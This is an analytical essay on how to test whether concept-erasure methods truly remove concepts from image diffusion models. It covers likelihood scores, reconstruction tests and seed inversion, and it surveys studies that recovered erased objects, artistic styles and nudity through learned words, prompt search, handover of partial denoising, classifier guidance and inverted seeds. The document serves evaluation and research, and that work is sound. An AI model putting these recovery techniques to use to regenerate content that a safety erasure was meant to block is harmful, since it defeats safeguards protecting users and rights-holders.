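This gap measures how much more likely the picture becomes once the model has the prompt or, equivalently, how much more likely the prompt becomes given the picture. For a photograph of a church, the prompt "a church" should produce a clearly positive gap and "a photo" a small one. A gap of zero means that the prompt gives no information about the picture, and a negative gap means that the prompt makes the picture less likely.

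A gap near zero can occur with either a high or a low null error. The null error is high if the model can no longer denoise churches at all, and low if it denoises them well but has lost the link with the word "church". Telling these cases apart requires reporting both errors as well as the gap.

Image generators already use the same two predictions in classifier-free guidance. If $e_0$ is the network's prediction under the null condition and $e_1$ is its prediction under the prompt, the program computes $e_0+\alpha(e_1-e_0)$ at each step, with $\alpha$ greater than one. This exaggerates the prompt's contribution and makes pictures follow their prompts more closely.

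### Scoring with the erased prompt

The ESD method, from Gandikota and colleagues, turns guidance round. Its aim is a new distribution in which a picture becomes less probable the more strongly the original model, with parameters $\theta^*$, associates it with the concept:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Applying Bayes' theorem and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

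$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow e_0-\eta\,(e_1-e_0)$$

Training needs no outside pictures. At each step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised picture from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once without, and an update moves the edited model's prediction towards a target computed from these two predictions. The erasure takes a thousand such updates.

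This target makes it risky to score with the erased prompt. In an idealised case, we assume that the original prediction $e_1$ for a church photograph is exactly right, training reaches its target on this photograph, the prediction under the null condition stays at $e_0$, and $\eta$ is 1. We measure errors in units of the squared length of $e_1-e_0$.

| Model | Error under the null condition | Error under "church" | Gap |
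|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| After ESD | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The new prediction is $e_0-(e_1-e_0)=2e_0-e_1$. It misses the true noise, $e_1$, by $2(e_1-e_0)$, twice as far as $e_0$ does, so the squared error is four times as large. The gap flips from +1 to −3 although nothing about the photograph was removed. The word still moves the prediction just as far along the same line, but in the opposite direction. The network has to encode what a church looks like to point away from churches so precisely.

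The flip doesn't depend on a perfect original. Suppose $e_1$ misses the true noise by a remainder $r$ that has nothing to do with the direction $e_1-e_0$. The three errors are then, on average,

$$\lVert r\rVert^2 \;(\text{original, prompt}), \qquad \lVert r\rVert^2+1 \;(\text{null}), \qquad \lVert r\rVert^2+(1+\eta)^2 \;(\text{erased, prompt})$$

The remainder cancels in the subtraction, so the gap after erasure is $-\eta(2+\eta)$, which is −3 when the erasure strength $\eta$ is 1 and −15 when it is 3. Stronger erasure of this kind makes the score look more like ignorance but leaves the null prediction unchanged.

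A diffusion classifier run on such a model would do worse than chance. For every photograph of a church, the label "church" would have an unusually high error, so the classifier would tend to choose another label. Similarly, Kaleem's suppressed language models gave true birthplaces abnormally low scores.

Real models may depart from this calculation in several ways. ESD trains on partly denoised pictures that the edited model generates itself, and fewer of these contain the concept as erasure proceeds. The tester, however, scores noised versions of real photographs, on which training may never have enforced the target. The null prediction can also change. Gandikota and colleagues describe two versions of ESD. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the text enters the network, while ESD-u changes the other weights, which shape pictures under any prompt, so ESD-u in particular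 may raise the error under the null condition. Other methods affect only some timesteps. *Set You Straight* (2025) reverses the direction of guidance in the middle and late stages of denoising but leaves the early stages alone to preserve the picture's layout. Averaging over all timesteps would dilute the change, so reporting errors by timestep is more informative.

A negative gap also doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* describes models trained without any pictures in Van Gogh's style. When prompted for Van Gogh, they produced pictures in a recognisable style of their own, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy backgrounds, and this style was consistent across training runs. In such a model, the name could easily raise the error on a picture in Van Gogh's actual style, even though the model never learned that style.

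### Which conditions to test

The erased prompt can mislead in both directions, so a fair test also has to score the same pictures, with the same noise, under other conditions. The table gives errors relative to the original model in two extreme cases. These errors are predicted from the mechanism, not measured.

| Condition | If erasure only blocked the name | If erasure removed the concept |
|---|---|---|
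| Erased prompt | Higher | Higher |
| Synonyms | Little changed | Higher |
| Null condition | Little changed | Higher |
| Condition learned from images | Low | Higher than in the original |

Scoring the erased prompt cannot distinguish the two cases. It is still worth doing because it shows whether the method had any effect and whether it overshot the null prediction, as in the calculation above.

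Synonyms test whether the change is tied to a word. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) already does this with generated images. After erasing "airplane", it generates 200 pictures with "jet", "aircraft" and "plane" and classifies them with CLIP. Measuring the denoising error on real photographs of aeroplanes under the same words would take little extra work. If the error stays low for "jet" and rises for "airplane", the model has kept the visual knowledge and lost one name for it. If the error rises for every name, the result is less clear, since a method may block a whole group of related words and still leave the visual knowledge intact.

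The null condition measures denoising error without a prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes methods that steer generation away from a concept from methods that lower the concept's unconditional likelihood. The null error is the most direct estimate of that likelihood, but a weak one, because a noised photograph of a church still shows walls, sky and a tower, which a network can denoise fairly well without knowing anything about churches in particular. A model damaged in general will have a higher null error on everything, so the useful quantity is how much more the error rises on churches than on, say, castles.

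For the last condition, the tester keeps the erased model's weights fixed and adjusts the numbers that represent an invented word to minimize the denoising error on a few example pictures, then scores other pictures of the same concept using that word. This can find a way to elicit the concept when no existing word does. With this technique, Lu and colleagues got erased objects to reappear far more often with some erasure methods than with others. But the invented word also carries information from the examples, so much of what looks like memory could come from them, unless a model that never learned the concept does clearly worse after the same treatment.

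### Likelihood tests on erased models so far

Nobody seems to have published a test that runs the diffusion classifier on an erased model and reports how its accuracy changes under these conditions. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews the existing audits, which search for prompts, supply part of a picture, alter the denoising path or briefly retrain the model, and then check whether the model can generate the concept again. A few studies come close to a likelihood test.

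*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* compares the denoising errors of an erased model with those of a retrained reference. Its measure, FADE, has each model generate pictures for the same prompt and then calculates how much worse the other model denoises them. The first half of the measure, for a picture $x$ from the retrained model, is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{retrained}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{unlearned}}(x\mid c)} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\sum_{t>1}\gamma_t\left(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_u\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_r\rVert^2\right)$$

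where $\epsilon_u$ and $\epsilon_r$ are the two models' predictions and $\gamma_t$ weights the timesteps. The approximation assumes that the bound falls short of the true likelihood by a similar amount in both models, which erasure could upset.

For the style of Monet, two retrained models differed by 0.27 on this measure. The model before erasure was 84.4 from the retrained reference, and ESD increased the distance to 180.9, although a style classifier no longer recognised Monet in any of the pictures. Picasso and Van Gogh showed the same pattern. One possible reason for the increase is that ESD's training target overshoots the null prediction. The result shows that the erased model doesn't behave like one that never learned the style. It doesn't show whether the model retains knowledge of the style, because the test scores generated pictures rather than Monet's own, and a badly damaged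 model would also be far from the reference.

In *ReTrack*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) scored the forgotten pictures themselves. They worked mostly with small models that take no prompt, and estimated the likelihood with a different method that Yang Song and colleagues introduced in 2020. It runs the picture back to a seed along a fixed path and combines the probability of the seed with how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it. This avoids the bound but takes more computation.

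In one experiment, a model was trained on images of handwritten digits and a small share of T-shirts. After unlearning with ReTrack, it no longer generated T-shirts, and their negative log-likelihood rose from 0.81 to 8.28. For single photographs from CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood barely changed. It was 3.22 before unlearning, 3.44 after ReTrack and 3.21 after an earlier method called SISS. But both methods made the models worse at restoring the photographs from partly noised versions. Similarity to the original fell from 0.54 to 0.37 with ReTrack and to 0.45 with SISS.

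A model trained without any T-shirts should assign them a low likelihood, but a model trained without one particular photograph of a frog may still assign it a fairly high one, because the training data included thousands of other frogs. A small change in the score might therefore be the right result for the photographs, but confirming this would require comparison with a model retrained without them. Averaging may also make the change look smaller than it is. Such likelihoods are usually given in bits per colour value, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If these scores follow that convention, a rise of 0.22 amounts to about 680 bits for the whole picture.

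Some researchers now build such scores into their erasure methods. *SDErasure*, by Miao, Fang and colleagues, uses a diffusion classifier, and *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) trains the model under an explicit limit on the likelihood of the unwanted content. A poor score on the same measure is then weaker evidence of forgetting, because the model was trained toward that score.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) provides the most thorough check of a probability-based measure against what models generate. It estimates the smallest change to a model's distribution over denoising chains that would bring back an erased concept. The paper tested 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, sampling 1,500 images from each model in ordinary use. Concepts reappeared less often where the required change was larger (rank correlation −0.76).

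## What do erased image models still know?

Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring the erased concepts back in several ways, generating more than 100,000 pictures. They wanted to know which of two changes each method had made. Bayes' theorem splits the log-likelihood of a picture $x$ under a prompt $c$ into three terms:

$$\log p(x\mid c) = \log p(x) + \log p(c\mid x) - \log p(c)$$

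A photograph of a church becomes unlikely under the prompt "a church" if either of the first two terms falls. The second, $p(c\mid x)$, measures how strongly the model connects the picture with the word, and is the term guidance exaggerates. A method that lowers only this term steers generation away from churches when the word is in the prompt, but churches remain as likely as before among pictures generated without a prompt. Lu and colleagues call this guidance-based avoidance. They contrast this with destruction-based removal, which lowers the unconditional likelihood, $p(x)$, so that churches become rare whatever the prompt.

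Some safety mechanisms only steer generation away from a concept. Systems such as Safe Latent Diffusion, as described in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), subtract an extra guidance term for unsafe content during generation. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, so its prediction under the null condition is unchanged too. Methods that retrain the weights could either avoid the concept or remove it, though *Set You Straight* notes that they often achieve avoidance by turning the conditional prediction away from the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) draws a similar distinction and tests it by lightly retraining erased models.

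### Asking by name and by other routes

Ten of the thirteen concepts were objects, such as churches, parachutes, chainsaws and a breed of spaniel. The other three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The researchers used an image classifier to check whether each object appeared in the generated pictures. They used CLIP similarity for the styles, so the percentages below cover only the objects.

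ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE change the model's response to the concept's name. Gradient ascent raises the denoising error on 500 pictures of the concept, and the researchers stopped it after at most 60 updates to limit the damage to everything else. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to generate the concept better, then subtracts 1.75 times the resulting weight change from the original weights. RECE calculates which prompt representations evoke the concept and edits the cross-attention weights accordingly. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

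The table gives Lu and colleagues' measurements of the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the erased object. For the "learned word", they fitted the representation of an invented word to 100 pictures of the object. "Prompt search" is an automated search for wording that makes the object reappear. In the completion tests, the original model started the picture and the erased model finished it. The last column gives the accuracy on concepts that the erasure method was not supposed to affect.

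| Method | Name | Learned word | Prompt search | Completion after 5 of 50 steps | Completion after 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
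| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

Under ordinary prompts, all seven methods look successful, and UCE and gradient ascent differ by less than four percentage points. But when prompted with a learned word instead of the object's name, UCE's models produced the erased object 71.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the models treated with gradient ascent. UCE had mostly changed how its models responded to the name, while gradient ascent had changed much more, including the models' ability to draw other things. Accuracy on unrelated concepts was 52.2% for gradient ascent and 75.0% for UCE.

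General damage cannot explain most of the result for gradient ascent. The model still draws unrelated objects about half the time, so general damage alone would leave it drawing the erased object far more often than 0.6% of the time. But Lu and colleagues don't report what happens when they learn a word for an unrelated object in the same damaged model, so the learned word could have failed partly because the model no longer responds well to new words.

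The same procedure achieved nothing on the model erased by gradient ascent, which is evidence against the worry that the 100 examples alone supply the object. But gradient ascent pushes a model away from the object, whereas a model retrained without the object would only lack it. The comparison did not include a retrained model, which might learn a new object from examples quite easily.

### Finishing a picture that another model began

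The completion test resembles extraction strength for text. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model runs the rest with the ordinary prompt. If erasure only keeps the model from starting an image of a church, the model should still be able to finish one.

RECE's models produced the object in 7.2% of cases under prompt search, but in 36.5% when they took over from the original model after five steps. STEREO trains against prompts that bring a concept back, so its low score under prompt search is weak evidence of removal. Its models also rarely produced the object when tested with the learned word or the five-step completion, but they did so 21.2% of the time when they took over after ten steps.

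The original model might have settled some of the picture's content before the handover, depending on when denoising fixes the kind of content. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2026) collects estimates that put this point between steps 500 and 800 on the usual scale, which counts down from 1,000. If the 50 steps are evenly spaced, the five-step handover comes at about step 900, before any of the estimates, and the ten-step handover at about step 800, the edge of the range. So RECE's 36.5% is better evidence of what the erased model retains than STEREO's 21.2%.

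Timing may also explain why the test works on methods that redirect guidance. Park and Park found that, for prompts tied to memorised pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt's influence peaked at high noise, before the content was settled. If ordinary prompts behave similarly, a handover after five or ten steps skips much of the stage when altered guidance has the most influence.

Lu and colleagues also gave the models a finished picture of the object with a white square over the centre and had them fill it in. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 69.1% for every erasure method, including gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the original model. These figures are weaker evidence of retained knowledge than they seem, because the square covers only about a fifth of the picture and a classifier could recognise a garbage truck from the rest.

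The researchers' CLIP scores avoid this problem because they cover only the part inside the square. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. By this measure, ESD-u filled the gap with something less like the erased object than gradient ascent did, although ESD-u's accuracy was nearly seven points higher. A model could produce a good patch by continuing the surrounding colours and edges, so this test is weaker evidence of whether it remembers the object than the completion test is.

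### Adding noise or an outside classifier

The usual sampler for these models is deterministic, so the seed, prompt and network together determine the picture. Lu and colleagues tried samplers that add fresh noise at every step. When the prompt was the concept's ordinary name, a standard sampler of this kind brought the erased object back in 13.0% of cases for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. Adding more noise than usual raised these rates to 27.7%, 30.7% and 21.9%.

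Part of that last increase may come from choosing among more pictures. For the extra-noise test, the researchers generated 24 pictures per prompt with different settings and kept the one that CLIP rated most like the concept. UCE's models drew a church 4.4% of the time under ordinary prompts, and at that rate 24 independent attempts would produce at least one church about 66% of the time. Attempts with the same prompt are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a fair comparison would still give the ordinary sampler 24 attempts. The result shows that prompting with the concept's own name can still produce the object, but not that extra noise finds knowledge that repeated ordinary sampling would miss.

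To support the method, Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that the network retains a weak trace of the concept, which is the claim in dispute. Random noise also gives almost any picture some tiny probability, even in a model that never learned what the picture shows.

The final version of the study adds a more direct test of the two terms in Bayes' theorem. Lu and colleagues trained a small separate classifier to recognise the concept in partly noised pictures. During generation, the classifier's gradient pushes each partly denoised picture towards the concept. The classifier thus provides an outside estimate of $p(c\mid x)$, the term that avoidance distorts, while the erased model still provides $p(x)$. If erasure only redirected guidance, the object should reappear in the generated pictures. If the model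 now gives all pictures of the object a very low unconditional likelihood, it is unlikely to complete the pictures that the classifier pushes towards.

The percentages of recognised objects were as follows:

| Method | Extra noise | Classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| RECE | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Task vector | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
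| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The classifier has learned what the object looks like, so some of the recovered content could come from it. But it fails almost completely with gradient ascent, which shows that it can't produce recognisable objects with just any network. Retained knowledge is the most plausible explanation for the UCE and ESD-x results because they agree with those from the learned word and the completion tests, which help the model in different ways.

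The task-vector method is harder to categorize. Its models yielded the object in only 6.2% of cases with a learned word and 2.4% in the five-step completion, but in 30.2% with the classifier. A tester who ran only the first two tests would have classed it as removal.

Lu and colleagues also prompted the models with the concept's name at successive stages of erasure. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the concept gradually deteriorated into something similar. With the two versions of ESD, the change was more abrupt, and the replacement images were more varied and closer to what the model generates without a prompt. These results fit the distinction between destroying a concept and steering away from it, but task-vector models that deteriorate this way can still produce the object under classifier guidance. Lu and colleagues accept that the division is not absolute and conclude that most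 existing methods mainly steer the model away from the concept.

### What these results say about likelihood

All of these tests generate pictures. Fitting the learned word uses denoising error, but Lu and colleagues report how often the object then appears, not how low the error becomes. Like teacher forcing for text, the completion tests start from material the model might never have produced. But they then let the erased model generate the rest instead of scoring a known continuation.

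With the ordinary prompt, the share of pictures that show a church estimates the total probability of church pictures under that prompt and sampler, which is different from the likelihood of one particular photograph. With extra noise, a classifier or a head start, the share estimates a probability under the changed procedure. A high share can show that the erased model retained enough information about churches to help produce the pictures, provided that a model without that information would do worse with the same help, but it doesn't give a value for $p(x)$ in the erased model.

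Failed attempts at recovery are therefore only indirect evidence that a method lowered the unconditional likelihood. A tester could measure this likelihood more directly by counting churches among pictures generated without a prompt, but churches might be so rare that the count would need a very large sample. Measuring the denoising error on real church photographs under the null condition avoids that problem. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, 2026) comes closer to a direct measurement because it uses an empty prompt. It finds erased concepts in more than half the pictures for nearly all categories, but it starts from seeds computed from pictures of those concepts.

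### Forgetting one picture

A person whose portrait was in the training data may want the model to forget that portrait without forgetting faces. Park and Park call this data unlearning and consider it harder than erasing a whole group of similar pictures, because the model must still produce pictures much like the forgotten one. They use a test from Alberti and colleagues (2025), who developed the SISS method. The tester adds noise to the picture up to an intermediate step, such as step 250 of 1,000, has the model restore it without a prompt, and compares the result with the original.

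This test is close to reading a score. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the share of the mixture's variance that still comes from the picture at step $t$. The noised picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

If the model removes all its predicted noise in one jump, its reconstruction $\hat{x}_0$ differs from the original by

$$\hat{x}_0 - x_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\bigl(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr)$$

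The reconstruction error is then the denoising error multiplied by a known factor. According to figures cited by Park and Park, the picture and noise are equally strong around step 259, where the factor is 1. By step 675, the noise has a hundred times the picture's variance, and the factor is about 10. In practice, the model usually restores the picture over many steps, each starting from the previous result, so mistakes can build up. Testers also often compare the original and restored pictures with SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images, instead of measuring pixel distance. Like a likelihood probe, the test starts with the forbidden picture, but it judges a generated one.

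An idealised model shows why a picture can disappear while its concept remains. Suppose that a model has memorised its training pictures $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and learned nothing else. Its best guess at the original behind a noised picture is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

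At high noise, thousands of pictures fit the input almost equally well. If 5,000 of them are frogs, deleting one hardly changes the average. At low noise, the input resembles one picture so closely that this picture has nearly all the weight in the average, and deleting it moves the guess to the next most similar frog. The model still produces frogs after the deletion, as would a model retrained without that picture.

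Real networks blend similar pictures instead of storing each one, but Park and Park describe a comparable progression. Above roughly step 750, the partly denoised pictures have hardly any recognisable content. Between steps 750 and 250, the picture's general subject takes shape, and below step 250 the path converges on individual training pictures. They restricted gradient ascent to one of these ranges at a time in a small model trained on points arranged in two half-moons. Using only the lowest range damaged the samples without making the model forget. The middle range worked best for forgetting individual points.

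They found that the middle range also matters for photographs. After using SISS to unlearn faces from the CelebA-HQ collection, they measured the size of the training-loss gradient for the forgotten pictures at each step, and it had increased most in the middle range. Averaging over all steps would dilute a change concentrated there, which may be one reason the likelihood of single CIFAR-10 photographs barely changed in the *ReTrack* experiments.

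Restoration may also be poor because gradient ascent often makes the results noisy and distorted, and a distorted face differs from the original whether or not the model has forgotten it. Park and Park found excess fine-grained detail in the forgotten pictures after unlearning but none in the retained ones. They therefore propose a version of the SSCD measure that accounts for how far the restored picture has moved from the original. They also confine the unlearning updates to chosen steps and to coarse visual features, and report that this improves both forgetting and picture quality. Unlearning should not aim for the lowest possible similarity, because the retrained reference would normally turn the noised portrait into a plausible face.

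For a picture memorised together with its caption, Park and Park use a score that needs no copy of the original:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\rVert^2$$

This guidance norm measures how far the caption moves the prediction, whatever the direction. For an erased concept, it would detect an effect of the name that the gap between conditional and null errors can hide. In the idealised ESD calculation with $\eta=1$, that gap changes sign, but the guidance norm stays the same. A large norm would show that the name still strongly affects the prediction, but not that this effect comes from accurate knowledge of the concept.

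Erasing a concept also may not remove a particular picture of it. The reconstruction test uses no prompt, so a method that changes only the model's response to the word "church" should leave a memorised church photograph about as easy to restore as before, and the photographer would gain very little from the erasure.

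## Does a seed that rebuilds a forbidden image prove that the model remembers it?

Diffusion inversion runs the usual deterministic sampler backwards, from a picture to a seed that should regenerate it. A tester might invert a picture of a church through a model that supposedly forgot churches, and find that the resulting seed makes the model draw that church again. This alone may not prove that the model still knows what churches look like.

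*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick et al., 2025) turned this idea into a test. It proposes that after a concept is erased from a model, no likely seed should produce a good image of that concept. The test considers only likely seeds because a long enough search might find some bizarre seed for almost any picture. If a model could draw a church only from a seed that would never come up by chance, it would have forgotten churches for most practical purposes.

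The researchers tested nine erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The six concepts to be erased were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish). Not every method was tested on every concept. For comparison, the researchers inverted pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as examples of content nobody had tried to erase. The inversion program received each picture and its caption.

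### Reconstruction quality and relative distance

The researchers judged the rebuilt images by their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the average pixel error on a logarithmic scale. A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and 25 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 5.6% of the full brightness range. The average was above 27 decibels for every combination of method and concept.

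They then calculated the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each seed under the Gaussian distribution from which the sampler normally draws seeds. If $E$ is the set of erased pictures, $R$ the reference set and $\mathcal{N}$ the Gaussian, the relative distance is

$$d_{\mathcal{N}}(E,R)=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(E),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}{\mathrm{EMD}\big(\mathrm{NLL}(R),\,\mathrm{NLL}(\mathcal{N})\big)}$$

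EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. A relative distance of 1 means that the seeds of erased pictures are as far from normal draws as the seeds of ordinary photographs are. A large value would indicate forgetting, which the researchers illustrated with an invented case that scores 43. The highest value they found for a real model was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, so they concluded that the models had not forgotten.

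The published numbers match this formula only if the distances are squared. For parachutes and ESD, the detailed results give a slightly lower ratio of 2.43, from distances of 386,000 and 159,100. Their square roots are 621 and 399 nats, so the seeds of the erased pictures were about 1.6 times as far from normal draws as the seeds of the COCO photographs.

The supplement to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* also reports the same measurements on the unmodified model:

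| Concept | PSNR, unmodified | PSNR, erased models | Relative distance, unmodified | Relative distance, erased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 | 34.1–34.3 | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
| Van Gogh | 27.6 | 27.2–27.6 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |
| Church | 28.7 | 28.7–28.8 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 | 28.9–29.0 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.3–32.5 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |

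Erasure barely changes the reconstruction quality (PSNR), and the relative distance depends more on the concept than on whether it was erased. Erasure may have left these pictures as accessible as before, or the test may not detect what erasure changes. PSNR may mostly reflect the component that compresses and decompresses pictures, since that component limits how good any reconstruction can be and these erasure methods don't change it.

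The relative distance also compares generated pictures of the erased concept with real photographs from COCO. The study followed a protocol in which the original Stable Diffusion generates the pictures of the concept. This difference may partly account for ratios other than 1, which would explain why the unmodified model's ratios range from 0.52 to 2.17.

### Where typical seeds lie

A seed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a list of $D = 4\times64\times64 = 16{,}384$ numbers, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Its negative log-likelihood is

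$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2}$$

The squared length $\lVert z\rVert^2$ averages 16,384, so a typical seed has a length of about 128 and an NLL of about 23,248 nats. The NLL's standard deviation is $\sqrt{D/2}$, or about 90 nats. Nearly all random seeds therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

The most likely single seed is all zeros, which is far from that shell. Its NLL is only 15,056, so its density is $e^{8192}$ times that of a typical seed. But the region near the origin is so small compared with the shell that a sampler never draws a seed from it, and the network was not trained on such seeds. When Rusanovsky and colleagues prompted for a cat from the all-zero seed, the picture was poor.

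The same geometry had already caused problems for detecting unfamiliar pictures by their low likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes testing whether an input belongs to the typical set, the region that contains almost all samples, because the density may not be highest there. Scoring seeds by density alone would rank the all-zero seed above every seed the model ever uses. The relative distance avoids this mistake by measuring how far the NLL is from its typical value in either direction.

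By that standard, many inverted seeds are far from typical. In a model from which the EraseDiff method had removed nudity, the average NLL was 24,400 for nude pictures and 24,900 for COCO photographs. These averages are about 13 and 18 standard deviations above the normal value, so random sampling would practically never produce such seeds. The comparison with COCO therefore shows only that the seeds of forbidden pictures were no more unusual than those of ordinary photographs, not that either kind was likely.

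A normal NLL is also a weak test, because it depends only on the seed's length. For example, a seed of 16,384 ones passes perfectly because its length is exactly 128. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) therefore tests whether the numbers behave like white noise, which has no correlations, rather than testing length. Inverted seeds often don't behave this way. *There and Back Again* (2024) found that their numbers are much more correlated than those of random seeds and that patterns from the original picture remain visible in them.

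The inversion settings also affect the score. Rusanovsky and colleagues used a program that refines its estimate several times at each step. After enough refinements the NLL dropped sharply, and for one church picture, going from five refinements to ten reduced the PSNR from 26.3 to 16.9 decibels. The researchers chose five because it gave good reconstructions. A different number could have changed how likely the seeds appeared, even with the same model.

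### A typical seed can lead to an unlikely picture

Even an accurate seed likelihood is not the likelihood of the picture. If the sampler's path from seed to picture is an invertible function $z_0=F(z_T)$, the change-of-variables rule gives

$$\log p(z_0\mid c)=\log p(z_T)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_T}\right|$$

The last term accounts for how the sampler stretches and squeezes the space around a seed. Where it stretches the space, nearby seeds produce more widely spread pictures, so each picture is less likely. Shi and colleagues included this term in their *ReTrack* likelihoods, but the relative distance omits it.

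In 16,384 dimensions, even slight stretching matters. If erasure made the sampler stretch the space around a church's seed by an extra 1% in every direction, the picture's log-likelihood would fall by $16{,}384\times\log 1.01$, or about 163 nats, but the seed's NLL would not change.

The omission matters for concepts as well as single pictures. Suppose erasure worked so well that only one random seed in a billion still led to a church. Those seeds could all have ordinary lengths, and so an NLL near 23,248, because nearly every random seed does. Forgetting changes how many seeds lead to churches, and the likelihood of one such seed doesn't measure that number. In Lu and colleagues' terms, that likelihood cannot distinguish a model that steers away from churches from one in which churches have become rare.

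There is still some reason to look at the seeds, because if a model has learned its training distribution well, inversion should map familiar pictures to typical seeds and might map unfamiliar ones elsewhere. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) describes such a test for normalizing flows, a type of generative model with an exactly invertible path. If a picture's seed lies outside the typical set, the picture is probably unfamiliar to the model. However, *Further Analysis* cautioned that nobody had yet made typicality work for judging single pictures from general distributions. An atypical seed might suggest that the model has forgotten a picture, but a typical seed would be weak evidence that it remembers.

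Rusanovsky and colleagues also found that one picture can have many seeds. Using a model that had supposedly forgotten garbage trucks, they recovered 1,000 seeds for one picture of a garbage truck. The average cosine distance between these seeds was 0.71, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. They suggest that fully erasing a concept may therefore be intractable.

A thousand seeds could still be a tiny share of all possible seeds. These seeds also resemble one another more than random ones do. Two independent seeds of this size would have a cosine distance within a few hundredths of 1, but these are 0.71 apart, so they must share a substantial component. That component might be a trace of the garbage truck, which would fit the image patterns that *There and Back Again* found. Weng also describes inverted seeds as inherently preserving information about the concept.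 If the seed already contains the picture, the network may be able to rebuild it without remembering it.

### A network that has learned nothing

In the deterministic sampler, each partly noised picture $z_t$ is related to the slightly cleaner $z_{t-1}$ by

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are known constants. Inversion looks for a $z_t$ that satisfies this equation. If it finds one exactly, the sampler's next step subtracts the same noise term, divides by the same constant and lands back on $z_{t-1}$. That is true for any network, including one that predicts nonsense. Perfect inversion guarantees perfect reconstruction by algebra alone, and the seed has as many numbers as the compressed picture, so it has room to store all of it.

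A network that always predicts zero noise contains no information about churches, but inversion can still produce a seed that rebuilds the church image. Each inversion step only scales down the image's values, so the final seed is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\,z_0$, a faint copy of the original. If $\bar\alpha_T$ is 0.005, the copy has 7% of the original strength. The sampler then scales the values back up and recovers the image.

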